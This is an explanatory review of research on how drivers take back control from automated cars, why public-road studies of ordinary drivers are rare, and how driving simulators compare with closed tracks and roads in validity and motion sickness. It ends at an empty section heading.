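# Studying drivers of automated cars: why public-road studies are scarce, and how simulators, virtual vehicles and closed tracks compare

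## The settings in which drivers are studied, and how their results are judged

Research on drivers of automated cars belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers study what people do while a car drives itself and how well they drive in the seconds after they get control back. This work dates from the mid-1990s. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) note in *Transition to Manual* that most of it has taken place in driving simulators or on closed tracks, since cost and risk keep ordinary drivers out of prototype cars on public roads. Whether the results hold in ordinary traffic depends first of all on what the car leaves the driver to do.

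### What the driver still has to do

The engineering body SAE International (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 3 are the two at which the car both steers and controls its speed but still depends on a person.

At Level 2 (assisted driving), the driver is responsible throughout and must watch the road. SAE tells drivers that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". The car may give no warning, so if it fails to detect a stopped van, the driver has to notice the van and act. At Level 3 (conditionally automated driving), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver may look away and do a non-driving task such as reading or playing a game. The driver must still respond to a take-over request, the signal to resume control. From Level 4 upwards, the car does not depend on anyone responding.

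The difference affects how drivers behave. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, re-examined a track experiment in which drivers supervised a nearly faultless assisted system for 30 minutes. When the car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, 28 percent of the drivers hit it. Those who crashed had been looking at the road but had expected the car to deal with the object. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, staged the same event with a car that issued a take-over request before the object came into view, and nobody crashed. None of the 15 drivers in a comparison group crashed either, although they received no request. They used adaptive cruise control, which holds speed and distance but leaves the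 steering to the driver. The warning therefore cannot fully explain the result, and knowing who is responsible for steering probably matters a good deal.

(Pipkorn equates the automation in these experiments with Level 4 more than Level 3. What the driver had to do when the request came, though, is exactly the duty that defines Level 3.)

### One take-over, second by second

The experiment with the take-over request also recorded in detail how drivers took back control. The 33 drivers with automation sat in a Wizard-of-Oz car, a Volvo that seemed to drive itself while a person in the back seat drove it with a concealed wheel and pedals. After half an hour, a tone sounded and the display in front of the driver showed "Autopilot ending". The time budget, which is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard, was 9 seconds for 17 drivers and 18 seconds for the other 16. About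 half of the 33 were looking at a phone, a tablet or another non-driving task when the tone sounded.

On average, drivers looked at the display 0.8 seconds after the request, had a hand on the wheel at 2.7 seconds and first looked at the road ahead at around 3 seconds. They had switched the automation off, by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel, at 4.4 seconds (short budget) or 5.0 seconds (long budget). In the short-budget group, the car in front left the lane roughly 6 seconds after the request and revealed an inflatable car. Drivers began to steer around it about three quarters of a second later, when they were 2.5 seconds away from it.

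Stable driving is the last stage and the hardest to time. According to Pipkorn's thesis, researchers have no agreed way to measure whether it has gone well, so they look at whether the driver crashed, how close the car came to the obstacle, and how sharply it braked or swerved.

Take-over time covers only the part of this sequence from the request until the driver has switched the automation off or begun to steer or brake. In the Volvo it was 4.4 or 5.0 seconds. Take-over times are hard to compare because this definition allows different endpoints. In most simulator experiments, touching the brake or turning the wheel is enough to switch the automation off, so the measurement ends when the driver begins the evasive manoeuvre. In the Volvo it ended when the driver pressed a button, before there was anything to evade. Published take-over times range from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds, and some of that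 spread probably comes from differences in what researchers chose to time.

The number is also a poor measure of where people are looking. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) took 30 people onto a ring road in Gothenburg in a similar car. Their eyes were on the road about 75 percent of the time when they drove the car themselves, and about 41 percent when it seemed to drive itself. One second after a take-over request the figure was 8 percent, because the request had drawn their eyes to the display, and it took 15 seconds to return to normal. Yet *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same kind of drive, every driver had switched the automation off within 10 seconds, a few without once looking ahead. By the usual measure those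 drivers had completed the take-over. Displaying the request somewhere other than the instrument panel might give a better result, so the 15 seconds are partly due to this design.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Three of the Volvo drivers on the test track needed ten seconds or more. One was busy with a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat, and the other two failed to press the buttons properly on the first try. All three happened to be in the group that had 18 seconds to respond. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, avoids this problem by reporting when 90 percent of drivers had completed each step. The researchers interrupted people playing Tetris in a simulator without a moving platform. Nine in ten had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7,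 and had switched the automation off after 7 to 8. They had first glanced at the mirror and the speedometer only after 12 to 15 seconds, which the researchers took as a sign that they were grasping the traffic situation. People who had been driving by hand throughout also took time to react, so the automation and the game added at most 5 seconds of delay.

### Four places to run the experiment

Those results come from a test track, a public road and a projector-based simulator. Researchers can also use a newer method, the virtual-vehicle study, in which the participant wears a headset and the car or the traffic around it exists only in software.

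| Setting | What is real | What is staged | Who can be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | The driver, the seat, the wheel and pedals | Road, traffic and the car's movement | Nobody in a crash; some participants get motion sickness |
| Virtual-vehicle study | The driver; in some versions also a moving car | Traffic, and in laboratory versions the whole car | Nobody in a laboratory crash; the occupants if the car really moves |
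| Closed-track test | The car, its motion and the road surface | The hazard, any other traffic, often the automation | People in the car and staff on the track |
| Public road | The car, the road and other people's driving | Usually the timing of requests, sometimes the automation | The occupants and everyone else on the road |

The settings overlap more than a table can show. The study on the Gothenburg ring road took place in real traffic, but a person in the back seat played the role of the automation. Naturalistic studies, at the far end of the range, record people in instrumented cars in daily life and set them no tasks. They are highly realistic, but the researcher cannot control when events happen.

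### What it means for a setting to be valid

The terms used to compare a simulator with a road go back to *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982). Physical validity is how closely the simulator's layout, controls and responses match those of a real car. Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour on the road. Using a complete car body in front of a wide screen improves physical validity but does not establish behavioural validity.

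Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. A setting has absolute validity if it gives the same numerical values as real driving. It has relative validity if differences between conditions come out in the same direction or order, though the values differ. Suppose drivers on the road need 3 seconds to take over with empty hands and 5 seconds with a phone. A simulator in which they need 4 and 6 seconds has only relative validity. That is enough for someone choosing between two warning sounds, who needs to know which one gets drivers to take over sooner. A regulator setting a minimum takeover time needs absolute validity.

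In *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016) distinguish two tests of relative validity. The first is whether groups differ in the same way in the simulator and on the road, and the second is whether the individuals who do badly in one also do badly in the other. They compared a group of drivers averaging 35 years of age with a group averaging 77, in ordinary cars without automation. Lane keeping passed both tests, but speed control passed only the first. The older group controlled speed worse in both settings, but a person's speed control in the simulator did not predict their speed control on the road.

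Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's conditions resemble those in which the behaviour normally occurs. Running a study on a public road does not guarantee it. Eriksson and colleagues had people drive a Tesla on English motorways in real traffic, but prompted them to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds, far more often than they would on an ordinary commute.

### The same drivers, drugged, on a road and in a simulator

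An experiment on cannabis, which did not involve automation, shows how these definitions apply to real data. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* (Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues, 2015), 24 experienced drivers took capsules containing a placebo, 10 milligrams or 20 milligrams of THC, the main active compound of cannabis, on three separate days. Neither the drivers nor the staff knew which capsules were given on which day. Each day the participants drove on a motorway and then in a simulator without a moving platform.

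The researchers measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's sideways position in its lane. In a second task, the participants followed a car that kept changing speed. "Gain" is how strongly the driver copied those changes (1 is an exact copy, more than 1 an over-reaction), and "delay" is how long the driver took to respond.

| Average | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, road (cm) | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
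| Weaving, simulator (cm) | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Gain, road | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Gain, simulator | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Delay, road (s) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay, simulator (s) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Weaving differed by about a centimetre or less between the two settings and increased with the dose in both. Because a non-significant difference among so few people does not prove equality, Veldstra and colleagues also required the effect of the setting to be negligible in size, and it was. Weaving therefore met their criteria for absolute validity. However, results varied more in the simulator, so a study using only the simulator would not have detected the effect of the low dose, 10 milligrams, which was statistically clear on the road.

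Car-following differed between the road and the simulator. On the road, drivers over-reacted to the lead car by about a fifth, while in the simulator they copied it almost exactly. Delay also differed. It grew steadily with the dose in the simulator but peaked at the lower dose on the road, so Veldstra and colleagues concluded that it lacked even relative validity. That conclusion is less secure than the finding that car-following differed between the settings, because it relies on separate tests in each setting. The direct test of whether the drug acted differently in the two settings showed no significant difference. The degrees of freedom also imply that only eleven or twelve of the 24 drivers had complete car-following data from both.

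The simulator may not have caused the mismatch, because the two driving tasks were to some extent different. In the simulator, the lead car drove at up to 80 km/h and changed speed in cycles of 20 to 40 seconds. On the motorway, it drove at about 100 km/h with cycles of 50 seconds, and other cars sometimes cut in between. The road drive also always came first, when drivers had more of the drug in their blood.

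Blaauw had found nearly the reverse pattern in an earlier simulator. Speed control matched the road in absolute terms, but control of the sideways position had only relative validity, which he attributed to drivers not feeling the car move sideways. Since weaving was validated in one simulator and sideways control fell short in another, it makes no sense to call driving simulators valid in general. Each measure has to be validated for a particular task. A good match on weaving along a straight road doesn't show that the same simulator reproduces take-over times, which need a separate comparison.

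## Why few studies put ordinary drivers in automated cars on public roads

Checking a simulator's take-over times against the road requires road studies, and very few exist. The best count comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled all the experiments they could find up to December 2018. Only five of the 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total, used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of lecture slides by Martens and Zhang (2020), splits the same 129 studies by setting.

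| Setting | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of low or medium fidelity, from a desktop screen to a full cabin | 84 | 65% |
| High-end simulator with a moving platform | 40 | 31% |
| Test track | 2 | 2% |
| Public road | 3 | 2% |

The figure of three road studies in 129 covers only experiments on take-over time, and there is more road research than that on automated cars in general. Zhang and colleagues included a study only if it reported a mean or median take-over time and the driver was responding to a take-over request or a critical event. They excluded 103 records because nobody had measured a take-over time. They also left out take-overs that drivers began for reasons of their own, the kind that naturalistic studies mostly record.

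Later reviews don't help much with the count. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, covered 36 papers but included only simulator studies. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, estimated that researchers had published at least 200 take-over experiments by then. They reached that number by adding the titles they found for 2019 and 2020, but they didn't sort the new ones by setting.

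Researchers' descriptions of the gap have changed slowly. In 2017, Eriksson and colleagues wrote that only a minority of studies of highly automated driving had taken place on the road, and that most other road studies dealt with single functions such as adaptive cruise control. In 2022, Pipkorn reviewed the evidence that automation delays drivers' responses or makes them crash, and all of it came from simulators except one test-track experiment. By 2026, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues wrote in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that road research was growing but that most of the evidence still came from simulators.

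### Plenty of take-overs, but by professionals

Many take-overs happen on public roads. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements, occasions when a self-driving test car in the United States returned to human control. These cars had safety drivers trained to watch the road and intervene, and in about three quarters of cases the driver took over before the system had recognised a problem.

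Results from professional drivers are a poor guide to what ordinary drivers would do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, compares 1,143 real-car take-overs reported by four manufacturers with the largely simulated ones in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average in the real cars and 2.72 seconds in the collection. Liang and colleagues concluded that real-car times can differ substantially from simulator times. That may be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because the drivers probably differed as much as the settings did. Eriksson and colleagues quote an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events for Google's professional test drivers. Someone who is paid to watch for failures should be quicker than a volunteer who is reading when the request comes. Real-car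 data are therefore scarce for ordinary drivers, particularly those who have stopped watching the road.

### Danger, and who has agreed to it

Researchers most want to know what happens when a distracted driver gets control back a few seconds before a crash. In a 2013 experiment that became a model for later studies, Gold and colleagues gave drivers busy with a visually demanding task 5 or 7 seconds to take over. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would permit this in a real car without extreme precautions, such as obstacles made from balloons. Pipkorn thinks such events cannot be staged on a public road, and notes that ethical limits apply even on a track.

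Public-road studies are difficult partly because researchers can get informed consent from the participant but not from the people in the next lane, who would share the danger if the participant swerved. A track avoids this problem because the researchers know everyone on it.

The studies that ethics boards have approved fit this picture:

- At Southampton, the university's committee approved motorway drives in which Eriksson and colleagues told participants to follow a request only when they felt it was safe.
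- In Gothenburg, the regional board approved Pipkorn's experiments, which had staged obstacles on the test track but none on the public road.
- At Eindhoven, the university's board approved a study in which Bazilinskyy and colleagues did issue "urgent" requests in Dutch traffic jams. The participants, however, sat in the back of the car with a steering wheel that controlled nothing, while a professional drove from the front.

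None of this is a written rule against staging emergencies in traffic. De Winter and colleagues express doubt but do not describe a refusal, and most researchers probably never submit such a proposal.

Restricting road studies to mild events changes what they measure. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, take-over times averaged 2.25 seconds when the situation was highly urgent and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. They attribute the difference to drivers using the extra time, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A take-over time measured on a calm motorway therefore mostly reflects how long drivers choose to take. If it is longer than one from a simulated emergency, that does not show that people are slower on real roads.

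De Winter and colleagues also question whether the missing emergency experiment would be worth running. At 120 km/h, a car that gives 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle has to detect it 233 metres ahead. They doubt that sensors can do this reliably, and argue that a car able to do it should also be able to brake or steer by itself, so it would make little sense to hand the problem to a person who is reading. They also ask why companies should sell the public a car that is too dangerous to test on volunteers.

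The argument is strongest for motorway speeds. At 60 km/h, a car travels 117 metres in the same 7 seconds, a much easier distance for sensors to cover. The argument also doesn't address cases in which the car detects nothing. De Winter and colleagues point to crashes with Tesla's Autopilot, an assisted driving system, in which the car missed the hazard and so issued no take-over request. They call for more research on these "silent" take-overs. Staging one in traffic would be at least as dangerous as staging a late warning, so the ethical obstacle remains whichever emergency is the realistic one.

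### Few cars to test

For most of the time that researchers have studied take-overs, they could not buy a Level 3 car. Pipkorn gave the lack of reliable automated cars on sale as the reason for using a hidden driver. When Level 3 cars did go on sale, their automation worked only in narrow conditions. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such systems, originally limited them to 60 km/h on roads that physically separate opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can also change lanes when they must bring the car to safety without the driver.

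Two German carmakers sold Level 3 systems to private buyers. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz brought its Drive Pilot to the United States, where it was the first and only certified Level 3 product, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Germany it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in 2024, for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

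Both companies have since scaled back their Level 3 plans. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that the facelifted S-Class would have an advanced Level 2 system in the United States instead, while engineers worked on a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). BMW dropped its system from the 7 Series facelift in 2026. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot and Jeep, never sold a Level 3 system. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the group had put its programme on hold.

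It is unclear how many people bought either German system, but the number appears to be small. S&P Global puts the price at €6,000 to €7,000 and says that limited usefulness and regular deactivation disappointed customers. The consultancy TechInsights concludes in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW's system remained a novelty for most buyers. This is unlucky for researchers, because the frequent deactivations that annoyed owners are the events a take-over study needs to record.

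Cars already sold could still be useful for some studies. Researchers could use a BMW that drives itself only below 60 km/h to study how people resume control as a traffic jam clears, but not how they do it at motorway speed. According to BMW Group, the system also needs certain online services, which are valid for two years. Researchers using a car from 2024 would have to make sure that those services were still running.

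Level 3 development is moving ahead in China, but so far without ordinary drivers. On 2 December 2026, BYD announced a licence to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h on public motorways, and said that several of its Denza N9 cars were already driving in normal traffic. The licence applies only to BYD's own test cars, according to Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes*, and one of the company's managers expects customers to get Level 3 from about 2028. Volkswagen has permission for road trials in Hefei, where it also plans to collect data on a large scale, according to *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026). These fleets will probably generate a great deal of driving data, but if the people at the wheel are company test drivers, the data will have the same weakness as the American disengagement records.

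### Who is driving, for the law and for the insurer

The law affects road studies first by determining who is responsible for the car. Before the Tesla drives, Eriksson and colleagues told participants that they were responsible for safe operation whether or not the automation was on. The researchers cited recent amendments to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic laws, and did not encourage participants to take their hands off the wheel. Pipkorn notes that in Europe a UN rule has required drivers who supervise an assisted system to keep their hands on the wheel.

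These conditions make it hard to use a Level 2 car as a substitute for a Level 3 one. Researchers can signal that the car needs the driver's help, as Eriksson and colleagues did with a display and a recorded voice. But they can't let the driver read while waiting for the signal, so they can't measure how long the driver takes to return from reading, which is a large part of what they want to know.

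Regulation 157, which more than 50 countries and other parties to the UN agreement apply, allows the driver to look away. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car approved under this regulation would remove the conflict between the experiment and the driver's duties, but Mercedes-Benz and BMW have stopped equipping cars this way.

For prototypes, the permit matters more than the traffic code. BYD's licence does not replace the approval needed to sell the car. Matta notes that the manufacturer would be liable under that approval. A Chinese university that wanted to let members of the public drive such a car would presumably need both the manufacturer and the authority that issued the licence to agree.

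Insurance requirements can change who takes part. In Britain, the twelve people who drove the Tesla had all completed extended driver training, which Eriksson and colleagues describe as a legal requirement for insurance purposes. Because of this training, all twelve had already used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. None of the 26 people who did the matching task in the simulator had any experience with driver assistance. This difference in experience, which resulted from the insurance requirement, may explain part of any difference between the road and the simulator in how quickly drivers took over.

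The researchers also needed a qualified safety driver in the passenger seat, who could prompt the participant to take control, or press an emergency stop button on the car's central screen if the participant failed to react. Having a safety driver makes the study defensible, but it also gives participants a reason to worry less, since someone competent is watching the road too.

A hidden driver lets researchers run a study without an automated car, but can make it less clear who is responsible for the driving. In the Dutch study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the professional sat in the normal driving seat, so there was little doubt about who was driving. In Pipkorn's Volvo, control passed between the participant and the hidden driver, so responsibility is harder to assign, at least in the moments around a take-over.

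The method also usually involves deceiving participants. Bazilinskyy and colleagues instead told participants beforehand, on a form, that a person would simulate the automation. This makes consent more meaningful, but people who know that a professional is driving may trust the "automation" for the wrong reason.

Pipkorn's participants were all Volvo employees. She excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on automated driving, and balanced the groups by age and sex as far as possible. A company can probably insure its own staff more easily and show them unreleased technology with less concern about secrecy. But people who work for a carmaker may trust its cars more than the public does. In the track experiment with the assisted system, only drivers who reported high trust crashed, so this difference could affect the results.

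### Cost, and traffic that never repeats

The Dutch study also shows how much time and labour a small road experiment takes. It ran for five days in November 2024, with one participant in the morning and one in the afternoon, each for two to three hours. Every session needed a hired professional driver, an experimenter in the back and a Renault Espace that the team had rebuilt with screens, cameras and a dummy steering wheel. Ten people took part, but the team excluded two because of faulty sound recordings. The remaining eight were all professional driving assessors who train examiner candidates. Bazilinskyy and colleagues chose assessors to get an expert view of what a licensing test should demand, and did not intend the results to represent ordinary drivers.

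No two participants met the same traffic. Before each session, the team looked for congestion on Google Maps and drove to the most suitable jam nearby, sometimes on a provincial road when no motorway was suitable. The experimenter then issued a request if, for example, the gap to the car ahead grew beyond an estimated 5 seconds, or if a motorcycle or roadworks appeared. One participant might therefore get an urgent request among motorcycles and another a calm one before a tunnel. A simulator can present everyone with the same lorry at the same second, but a researcher on the road who wants to know whether a phone slows drivers' responses has to separate its effect from that of the traffic, which takes more participants than the budget usually allows.

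A common way to get more out of an expensive car is to ask each person to take over many times. Eriksson and colleagues planned about twelve take-overs per driver in twenty minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond about a second faster the second time than the first. An average over many requests probably makes drivers look quicker than they would be when the car surprises them on an ordinary journey. (Most simulator studies also use their participants more than once, so this weakness is not peculiar to the road.)

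De Winter and colleagues think convenience explains part of the shortage. Most universities lack the resources to test with a real vehicle, so they use simple simulators and recruit students. The standard take-over task is also convenient because it almost always yields reaction times that are easy to analyse. Giving drivers 5 to 7 seconds to take over works well, since with less time some participants crash and produce unusable data, and with more time their responses become long and varied.

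This is a harsh reading, and de Winter and colleagues, who have done such studies themselves, admit that hindsight may colour it. They also acknowledge that many take-over researchers do work with carmakers. Still, the explanation fits the numbers better than danger alone does. If danger were the only obstacle, there should have been many more road studies of calm take-over requests on motorways, which raise no great ethical difficulty, but Zhang and colleagues found only a handful of studies in real cars of any kind.

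### Assisted driving is already on the road

The claim that road evidence is scarce is much weaker for Level 2, because assisted driving is clearly no longer a prototype technology. Drivers can buy assisted cars almost everywhere. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes assistance systems as taking on more and more tasks while Mercedes-Benz and BMW leave Level 3 for the time being. The title of a 2026 article from Gasgoo, a news service that follows the Chinese car industry, gives an idea of the scale: *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun*. However, "smart driving" is a looser term than an SAE level, and an installation rate counts the cars that have a feature, not how often people use it.

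Researchers can record ordinary drivers using assisted cars without building a special car, hiring a hidden driver or staging anything. Bazilinskyy and colleagues name three naturalistic studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that give data on how often drivers take over from driver-assistance systems and why. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) continues this work. Recording daily driving also avoids the short duration of many take-over experiments. De Winter and colleagues had driving times for 91 such experiments, and in half of them the driving time per participant was 36 minutes or less. Hardly anyone becomes bored, drowsy or overconfident in that time, whereas the owner of an assisted car may use it for years.

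These recordings mostly contain a different kind of take-over. Level 2 drivers usually take control on their own initiative, for instance because a lorry is merging or the exit is near, not because a request interrupts a film or a game. Experiments have concentrated on requested take-overs, which account for 93 percent of the take-over times that Zhang and colleagues collected. Daily recordings are therefore a more natural place to look for silent failures of assisted systems than for the warnings that define Level 3, which hardly occur in them.

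Serious emergencies are rare even in a large fleet, and researchers can't control the driver's situation before one happens. Level 3 studies would also need enough owners to record, which carmakers' withdrawal from Level 3 has made less likely in Europe and the United States for the next few years. Evidence from public roads is therefore scarcest for ordinary drivers who are fully absorbed in something else when their Level 3 car prompts them to take over shortly before a real hazard.

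## What a driving simulator reproduces and what it leaves out

Most of what researchers know about that kind of take-over comes from simulators, where a late request endangers nobody. A computer generates the road, the traffic and the car's responses. How well the results carry over to real driving depends partly on how much of the experience of driving the simulator can reproduce.

### From the pedals to the picture

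A driving simulator works as a loop. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the wheel and presses the pedals. A vehicle model, a set of equations describing how a particular car responds, uses these inputs to calculate the car's new speed, position and acceleration. The computer then redraws the road from the new position, adjusts the sound and, if the driver sits on a moving platform, moves the platform. The driver notices the changes and corrects the steering or speed, which starts the loop again.

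In *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System*, Dols, Boix and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator they built around the body of a 2007 Fiat Croma. Three 55-inch screens cover 180 degrees of the driver's view. Magnetic sensors track the pedals, a load cell measures how hard the driver brakes, and another sensor measures the twisting force on the steering column. An electric motor gives the wheel the resistance it would have in a real car. When the simulated automation is driving, the same motor turns the wheel to match the car's path.

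Average speeds in the simulator differed by less than 1 km/h from those on the real Spanish road that it copies. Only five volunteers took part, and the speeds came from automated driving, so the match is good evidence that the software imitates the automation well but weak evidence that people behave normally in the driver's seat.

The Croma never moves, so it is a fixed-base simulator. In a moving-base simulator, the cabin usually stands on a hexapod, a platform whose six legs lengthen and shorten to shift and tilt the cabin in any direction. In some of the largest simulators, the whole hexapod runs on rails.

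### Why a platform runs out of room

People feel changes in speed and direction, but not speed itself. A simulator platform that copied the car's acceleration would have to travel 12.5 metres to reproduce gentle braking of 1 m/s² for five seconds.

The same problem arises when the car sways from side to side or repeatedly speeds up and slows down. Suppose its acceleration swings back and forth with amplitude *a* at frequency *f*. Integrating twice over time gives a displacement of amplitude *a*/(2π*f*)², so halving the frequency quadruples the distance. For an acceleration of 1 m/s², the platform needs this much room on each side of its centre:

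| Frequency | Time for one cycle | Room needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1 s | 0.03 m |
| 0.5 Hz | 2 s | 0.10 m |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 s | 0.63 m |
| 0.1 Hz | 10 s | 2.5 m |

Slow movements are also the ones that make people sick, and the effect peaks at about 0.2 Hz. Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) used this frequency in *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*. They drove 25 people around a closed airfield near Leiden, partly in a slalom with accelerations of about 1 m/s² and partly in stop-and-go driving with about 2 m/s². The same people also sat in a simulator that played back the drive. By the formula, copying the slalom takes 0.63 metres of travel to each side, and the stop-and-go driving 1.27 metres forwards and backwards, but the platform could move only about half a metre each way.

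Engineers deal with this by scaling the motion down and filtering it. Scaling also helps because people often find full-strength motion in a simulator too intense. Talsma and colleagues reduced sideways acceleration to 50 percent and forward acceleration to 70 percent. They then applied a washout filter, which passes quick changes on to the platform and removes slow ones. The driver feels the start of a movement, and the platform then drifts back towards its centre, ready for the next. Their filter began to weaken sideways motion below 1.4 Hz and forward motion below 1.9 Hz. With this scaling and a simple filter of this type, only about 7 percent of a 0.2 Hz acceleration would remain.

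For lasting accelerations, engineers can use gravity instead. If the platform and the picture tilt backwards together, the driver feels pressed into the seat, much as in a car that is speeding up. The tilt angle θ is given by sin θ = *a*/*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². An acceleration of 1 m/s² takes a tilt of about 6 degrees. A bend with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², like those on the airfield, would take 24 degrees, and emergency braking at 8 m/s² would take 55 degrees.

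The tilt also has to build up slowly enough that the driver does not notice the rotation. At 3 degrees per second, for example, the platform takes two seconds to reach 6 degrees, and a brief tap on the brakes is over by then. Talsma and colleagues left out tilt because it would have added little to quick slaloms and stops and might have introduced false sensations. Shifting the platform works for jolts and tilting it works for long, steady forces, but movements that last a few seconds tend to feel too weak with either method.

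In take-over research, the missing forces probably make simulator measures of how well drivers handle the car less reliable than measures of when they begin to act. A car cruising on a straight motorway hardly accelerates, so even a fixed-base simulator leaves out little force until the driver acts, which is when take-over time ends in most simulator experiments. The missing forces are largest during the hard braking or swerving that follows.

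### Carsickness on a road, a track and a platform

A driver who has been reading in a moving car for 20 minutes may feel unwell when the take-over request comes. A simulator can reproduce this only if its motion platform supplies slow movements, which are the ones it handles worst.

Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026), in *Does the Testing Environment Matter?*, tested how much is lost in a simulator. In earlier experiments, 47 people had ridden as passengers on a public road and on a compact test track, where the drive reproduced the road's motion. Papaioannou and Shyrokau fed the accelerations recorded on the road into a moving-base simulator at Delft University of Technology and recruited 28 other people to ride in it. These participants watched tennis and ice hockey on a tablet in their laps and counted how often an extra ball covered the real ball or puck, a task that kept their eyes off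 the road. Every minute they rated their sickness from 0 to 10 on the Misery Scale, and anyone who reached 6 (slight nausea) had to stop.

| | Public road | Test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | The same 47 | 28 others |
| Average age | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| Motion dose | High | High | 9 to 10 times lower |
| Average sickness by the end | 2.74 | 2.34 | 1.07 |

The motion dose adds up accelerations over the journey and gives the most weight to the frequencies that make people sick. It was low in the simulator because the platform had only 670 millimetres of travel and because Papaioannou and Shyrokau kept the tilt below the level people can perceive.

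The simulator delivered about a tenth of the road's dose but produced 39 percent of its sickness. Sickness may not rise in proportion to the dose, or the simulator may have made some people sick in ways the road did not. The ratings are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The two groups of people also differed, which complicates the comparison. They scored almost the same on average on a questionnaire about past motion sickness, 12.4 for the simulator group and 13.0 for the road and track group, but the simulator group was younger. Talsma and colleagues cite evidence that older people are less prone to sickness in cars but more prone to it in simulators, so the age difference could have pushed the result either way.

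Sickness clearly grew more slowly in the simulator, but it is less certain when the gap opened. When Papaioannou and Shyrokau corrected only for making two comparisons per minute, ratings differed significantly in every minute from the 14th onwards. After they corrected for all the comparisons across the 25 minutes, only minutes 15 and 16 remained significant in their table (their text gives 15 and 25). They suggest that simulator data may be valid up to a certain level of sickness. That could be right, but hardly anyone feels ill early in a drive in any setting, so similar ratings in the first minutes are weak evidence of validity.

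The airfield experiment avoids the problem of different groups because the same 25 people solved Sudoku puzzles as passengers in both settings. They too felt less sick in the simulator, but those who felt worst in the car also tended to feel worst in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.57 between their overall symptom scores. Talsma and colleagues conclude that the simulator has relative validity and that researchers might be able to convert its results with a correction factor. Each simulator would need its own factor, since the factor probably depends on the platform and the filter.

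### Sickness that the simulator causes

A simulator can also make people sick when the real drive would not. This can happen even in a simulator that does not move, because people see motion they do not feel. According to *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* (Hock, Kraus and colleagues, 2018), 80 to 90 percent of participants in simulator studies report some symptoms, and 5 to 30 percent feel too ill to finish. Automated driving may make the sickness worse, since people who are not steering find it harder to anticipate the next bend.

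Dropouts make a study more expensive and may also bias it, because the people who finish are those who tolerate simulators. If simulator sickness rises with age, a study will tend to lose older drivers, whose take-overs are of particular interest. People who stay despite feeling sick may lose motivation or avoid a task that makes them feel worse.

Kolff, Himmels and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness*, tested which motion errors do the most harm. They took 52 people through the same recorded city drive twelve times on BMW's largest simulator, each time with different errors. Some movements were too weak, some were missing and some were false, meaning the platform moved in a way the car would not have. False movements caused the most sickness, followed by missing ones and then weak ones. Errors in braking and accelerating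 were worse than errors in sideways motion, and errors in turning mattered least. The participants rode as passengers throughout, so the results apply better to the automated part of a Level 3 drive than to the moments after a take-over.

### Whether costlier simulators do better

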